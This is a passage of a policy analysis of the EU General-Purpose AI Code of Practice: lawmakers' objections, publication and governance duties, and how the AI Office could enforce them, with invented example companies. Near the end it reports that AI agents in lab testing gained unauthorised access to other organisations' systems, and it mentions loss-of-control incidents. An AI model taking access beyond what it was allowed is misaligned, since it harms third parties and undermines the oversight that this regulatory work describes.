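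The MEPs therefore won a duty to consider these risks, but the capability filter they had attacked remained. It is uncertain how far their letter caused the change, because civil society groups were also pressing the drafters. Benifei claimed some of the credit. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Andrews quotes him as saying that model providers had won "important concessions" and reports his view that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

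### The July 2025 questions about publication

On 9 July 2025, just before the Code came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that MEPs from several parties had sent written questions to the Commission. The MEPs complained of the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and of weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Andrews names five of the MEPs: Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak.

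The MEPs also objected to the procedure. They wrote that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Article 56 gives Parliament no right to be consulted, so this was a complaint about fairness. The complaint is reasonable if the report about the providers was correct, because the companies the Code was meant to guide would have seen the changes before the legislators did.

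Others noticed the change too. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, says in its notice *Code of Practice* that it and several human and civil rights groups urged Virkkunen to "bring back public transparency".

Measure 10.2 of the text that the Commission published the next day still contains a conditional duty to publish, so "removal" is too strong a word, although the MEPs may have been reacting to an earlier version. Companies must publish summaries of their Framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. They need not publish a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or a summary of the Framework if all their models meet that condition.

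The condition makes the duty easy to avoid. Publication has to help assess or reduce the risk, so the public's interest in knowing how a company manages risk is not enough on its own. One can argue that publication nearly always helps, since outside researchers may spot mistakes the company missed. But the Measure does not specify who decides, so the company will normally make the first judgment, and the AI Office would have to challenge it.

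Neither Bertuzzi nor Andrews reports an answer from the Commission to the written questions, and their articles probably appeared too early to include one. In a reply to the French Senate, which had also raised concerns, the Commission described the Code as a compromise that independent experts had written. It said it had passed the Senate's opinion to the experts before they finished. A similar answer to the MEPs would have placed responsibility for the changes on the drafters.

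### The co-chairs accept the Code

On 16 July 2025, a week after the questions, two of the five MEPs behind them, Benifei and McNamara, endorsed the Code. Writing as co-chairs of the working group, they called it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* quotes them as welcoming "a necessary first layer of protection", but also reports that they were worried about its implementation.

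The fullest summary, CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, helps to explain the change of tone. The co-chairs acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put considerable pressure on the drafting. They asked every provider to sign the Code and implement it in full, warned against signing for show, and said the Code would depend on the AI Office's ability to monitor companies and take action. By then the text was final, and several large companies had not decided whether to sign. Further criticism from the Act's own negotiators might have given those companies a reason to refuse. This is an inference, but it would explain why the two men defended the Code despite disliking the late changes.

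Some did not change their position. In a letter on LinkedIn, which Andrews also reports, Voss wrote that the group still felt the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty.

Lagodinsky separately objected to how the Code treats energy use. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume, but the Code allows an exemption when data are missing. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to fix this in its adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). In October 2025 he complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies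 between guidelines on AI Act*).

The Commission replied to the energy complaint that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman asked it to clarify that view. If the Commission is right, MEPs who wanted stricter board duties could not get them through the adequacy assessment either, and would have to wait for the Code's next review or seek a change in the law.

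### Why the governance duties escaped criticism

The March letter does not mention boards, executives or the division of responsibility within a company, and neither do the reported parts of the July questions or the published accounts of the co-chairs' statement. No known text by an MEP discusses these subjects, though an MEP may have raised them in a meeting. The press covered only some of what the co-chairs said in their reports to committee, but the European Parliament keeps recordings.

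Critics had plenty to object to in the governance duties. For instance, the drafters had dropped the overseers' right to information. One likely reason the MEPs stayed silent is that they mainly argued that the Code departed from what legislators had agreed in the Act, and the Act never mentions boards or sets governance duties as specific as the Code's. Industry groups were already complaining that the Code went beyond the Act, and a demand for stricter board duties would have invited the same complaint.

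The two issues the MEPs did contest still affect governance indirectly, although none of them is known to have made the connection. The first is the list of risks, which determines what an oversight committee must cover. Measure 8.1 assigns responsibility for systemic risks, so if Larkfield AI, the invented company from the previous section, decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, its risk committee has no duty under the Code to monitor it. Under the third draft, Larkfield could have left discrimination out without examining it. Under the final text, its staff must at least consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk and be able to explain their answer, which the committee can then challenge.

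Publication matters because the Framework describes who is responsible for what, and the public sees at most a summary of it. Measure 10.2 does not require the summary to cover those responsibilities. Larkfield could publish several pages about its safety tests without mentioning that Ms Vos, its chief risk officer, also runs product development. An investor or journalist could not learn from that summary that the person monitoring the risks also helps to create them.

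## How can the AI Office enforce the governance duties?

The AI Office receives a Signatory's full Framework, so it can learn things about Larkfield AI that investors and journalists cannot. It can ask why Ms Vos monitors risks that she helps to create, and press the company to change the arrangement. But the Commission can fine a company only if it shows that the company breached the AI Act itself, or obstructed or misled the Commission, so breaking Commitment 8 is not enough by itself.

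By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to dozens of companies. It does not appear to have fined any of them or ordered any measures.

### What the AI Office can learn from a company's documents

The main evidence is the Framework, which must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk (Measure 1.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days (Measure 1.4), so the Office should have the document about a week before launch.

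The Measure does not specify how detailed the description must be, so a company might write one paragraph naming a committee and a risk officer. Other documents can help the AI Office check that paragraph. Each updated Framework needs a changelog with reasons, so a company that dissolved its risk committee would have to disclose this. The report on each model must describe how the company decided to go ahead with it. If that account never mentions the committee, the AI Office has a reason to ask what the committee does, though not proof of a breach.

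The AI Office would learn more from the yearly Framework assessment, which must list any occasions when the company did not follow its Framework. But Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

Documents rarely show whether executives listen to a committee, but staff may know. The chairs who drafted the chapter recommended a reporting channel for AI whistleblowers, and the AI Office now has one. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with model providers can use it to report possible violations of the Act securely.

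### From a dialogue to a fine

*Article 89* (Future of Life Institute) allows the AI Office to monitor how providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. The formal powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026).

| Step | What the Commission can do | How it could help with a governance gap |
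|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss problems with the company informally | Ask who oversees systemic risk and suggest changes |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the company's Article 55 documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | Ask for a committee's mandate, membership or minutes |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that can extend to source code | Show whether the company missed or ignored a risk |
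| Measures (Article 93) | Request risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Secure binding promises to reorganise oversight |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a breach of the Act to which the gap contributed |

The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient, but it can evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk without requesting information first. Before asking for access to the model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures", which is the closest the enforcement articles come to mentioning governance.

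Article 93 is of limited use for enforcing the governance duties. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general documentation and the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission can also request mitigation of systemic risk, but only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Even if a new risk committee counts as mitigation, the Commission could not request one before then.

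The power to restrict or recall a model has no such precondition, but the Commission may use it only where necessary and appropriate. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls as an option "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It would be hard to justify recalling a model because its developer had no audit committee.

A negotiated solution is more plausible. During a structured dialogue, a company may offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Larkfield could promise to move risk monitoring from Ms Vos to another executive. If the Commission made that commitment binding, a voluntary promise under the Code would become a legal obligation.

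The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million and 3% of turnover for larger companies. If Larkfield had a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum would be EUR 60 million.

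### The procedural rules of July and October 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these cases. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement.

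The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct stops. A lack of oversight usually continues until someone fixes it, so if it breaches the Act, a company could not expect to avoid a fine just because the problem began years ago.

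Another set of rules was still in draft that autumn. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 12 October, with comments due by 9 November and adoption planned before the end of the year. There is no sign that it had been adopted by early December. The draft covers AI systems, meaning products built on models, when the same company makes both the model and the system or when the system is part of a very large online platform. A case about Commitment 8 would fall under the July rules.

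### Why breaking Commitment 8 is not enough for a fine

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure, and refusing access to a model. It does not list breaking a code of practice as a ground.

Codes matter only when the Commission sets the amount of a fine, when it must take into account any commitments the company made in them. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company that kept its commitments can ask for a lower fine, which gives some support to the MLex report that Signatories expected smaller fines. But a commitment might also count against a company that ignored it, since a company that promised in writing to separate two roles can hardly claim to have overlooked the risk of combining them.

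The Commission would therefore have to connect the missing governance to Article 55, most likely to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114 of the Act supports that connection. Under the recital, providers should continuously assess and mitigate those risks, "including for example" through risk-management policies, "such as accountability and governance processes". Governance is only an example of one possible measure, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article leaves out, but the wording makes it hard to argue that governance is unrelated to Article 55.

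This argument is stronger if the company also mishandled a risk. Suppose Larkfield's testers warned that a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, but nobody had the authority to delay the launch, and the company released the model without further safeguards. The Commission could argue that Larkfield failed to mitigate a known risk, and the confused responsibilities would explain the failure and help to prove negligence. If Larkfield had instead handled every risk well without a committee, the Commission would have almost no case. The Commission is therefore more likely to use governance failures as evidence in a case about another breach than to bring a case about governance alone.

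More directly, the Commission could formally request information from Larkfield about who oversees systemic risk, when they last met and what they decided. If Larkfield negligently or intentionally gave a false answer, the Commission could fine it without proving a breach of Article 55. A formal request also avoids the doubt about whether the Commission could fine Larkfield for a false statement in its Framework. That doubt arises because Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, whereas a Signatory sends its Framework under the Code.

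A Signatory relies on its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, so the AI Office must be able to check that evidence. Larkfield would therefore have a poor argument if it objected that a committee's minutes are not "necessary" for assessing compliance with a law with no mention of boards.

### A Signatory and a non-signatory without oversight

Suppose Larkfield dissolves its risk committee and nobody takes over the work. A second invented company, Dunmore AI, never signed the Code and has no oversight body either.

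Larkfield has broken Commitment 8. It must update its Framework, so the AI Office should find out within days of the company confirming the new version. Larkfield can no longer cite adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance on this point.

Dunmore has broken no promise, but the missing oversight will stand out if it submits the gap analysis that the Commission suggests to non-signatories.

The Code is better at exposing gaps in governance than at punishing them. The Commission can't fine either company just for lacking an overseer. It would need to show that the company failed to meet Article 55, and the maximum fine is the same for both. Larkfield would find it slightly harder to defend itself, because it accepted in writing that somebody should oversee systemic risk, while Dunmore can argue that its different approach works. But Larkfield could withdraw from the Code, which would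 leave it in much the same position as Dunmore.

### The first year, without enforcement powers

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office worked through discussion. It received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, called the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026).

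The Commission did not want a sudden change in enforcement in August 2026. It still calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them, keeping the formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. Dialogue suits governance quite well, because officials can suggest in a meeting that a risk officer should not also run product development, even though they might struggle to order it. But outsiders can't tell whether officials ever make such suggestions, because the Commission has described the dialogues only in general terms and has published nothing that shows whether they covered Commitment 8.

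### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which probably explains why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported dozens of recipients.

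The questions on systemic risk covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and how they take account of safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

No public account of the AI Office's requests includes a question about who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The closest question is the one about outside recommendations, because a full answer might explain who receives them and who decides whether to follow them. The full text of the requests is not public, so the AI Office may have asked more directly.

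Companies' advisers do not seem to expect such questions either. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers of models with systemic risk to review how they meet the four duties in Article 55. The "clear internal ownership" it recommends is for answering the AI Office's requests.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

In summer 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed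 the requests and their subjects in two speeches in October, but did not name the companies in the one she gave in Dublin.

Constantin writes that lawyers doubt the Act applies to such incidents, because it exempts research. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, which Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* reproduces, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On this reading, a model still in the laboratory is not yet a GPAI model, so its developer has no duties under Article 55 for that model.

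One argument against this reading rests on recital 114, under which providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and take measures throughout its life. In July 2026, Virkkunen likewise said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models and assess the mitigation measures before the models reach the EU market.

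Both sides are partly right. A company that releases a model must have done its safety work beforehand, and the Commission can examine that work. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that the company never releases, because the definition excludes such a model and a recital cannot override a definition.

The dispute matters less for governance than for incidents. Commitment 8 concerns how a company organises itself, so a Signatory that already sells one systemic-risk model must allocate responsibility whatever other models it is developing. The chapter's first recital also extends risk management to development before release. If an experimental model caused harm, the AI Office could reasonably ask what the oversight committee knew, since the same committee oversees the models on the market.

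### What MEPs have said about enforcement

MEPs who commented when the enforcement powers took effect worried more about whether the Commission would manage to use them than about what the law allows. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, McNamara told Bertuzzi there was a danger that the US administration would treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests". He pointed to the administration's reaction when the Commission sought to fine Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

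In the same article, Voss referred to the AI Office's "lack of capacities" and hoped that its staff would not waste energy on "niche concerns". He wanted them to follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Neither man mentions internal responsibility for risk in his published remarks, and an overstretched office could easily treat it as a niche concern.

The incidents raised the question of whether the EU had to learn of them from the press. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI, at least, notified the EU under the Act. Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. Commitment 8 includes managing the response to such incidents in its "ownership" responsibility, so a late or confused report would be one of the few outward signs that nobody was clearly in charge.

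### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to figures Virkkunen gave in reply to a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for many more staff, with 100 in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall.

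The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen has also promised more capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

The shortage is most serious for technical testing, which needs scarce specialists and has to keep up with each new model. Checking governance takes far less work. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A few officials could read that many Frameworks, compare them with Measure 8.1 and write to the companies whose answers are vague.
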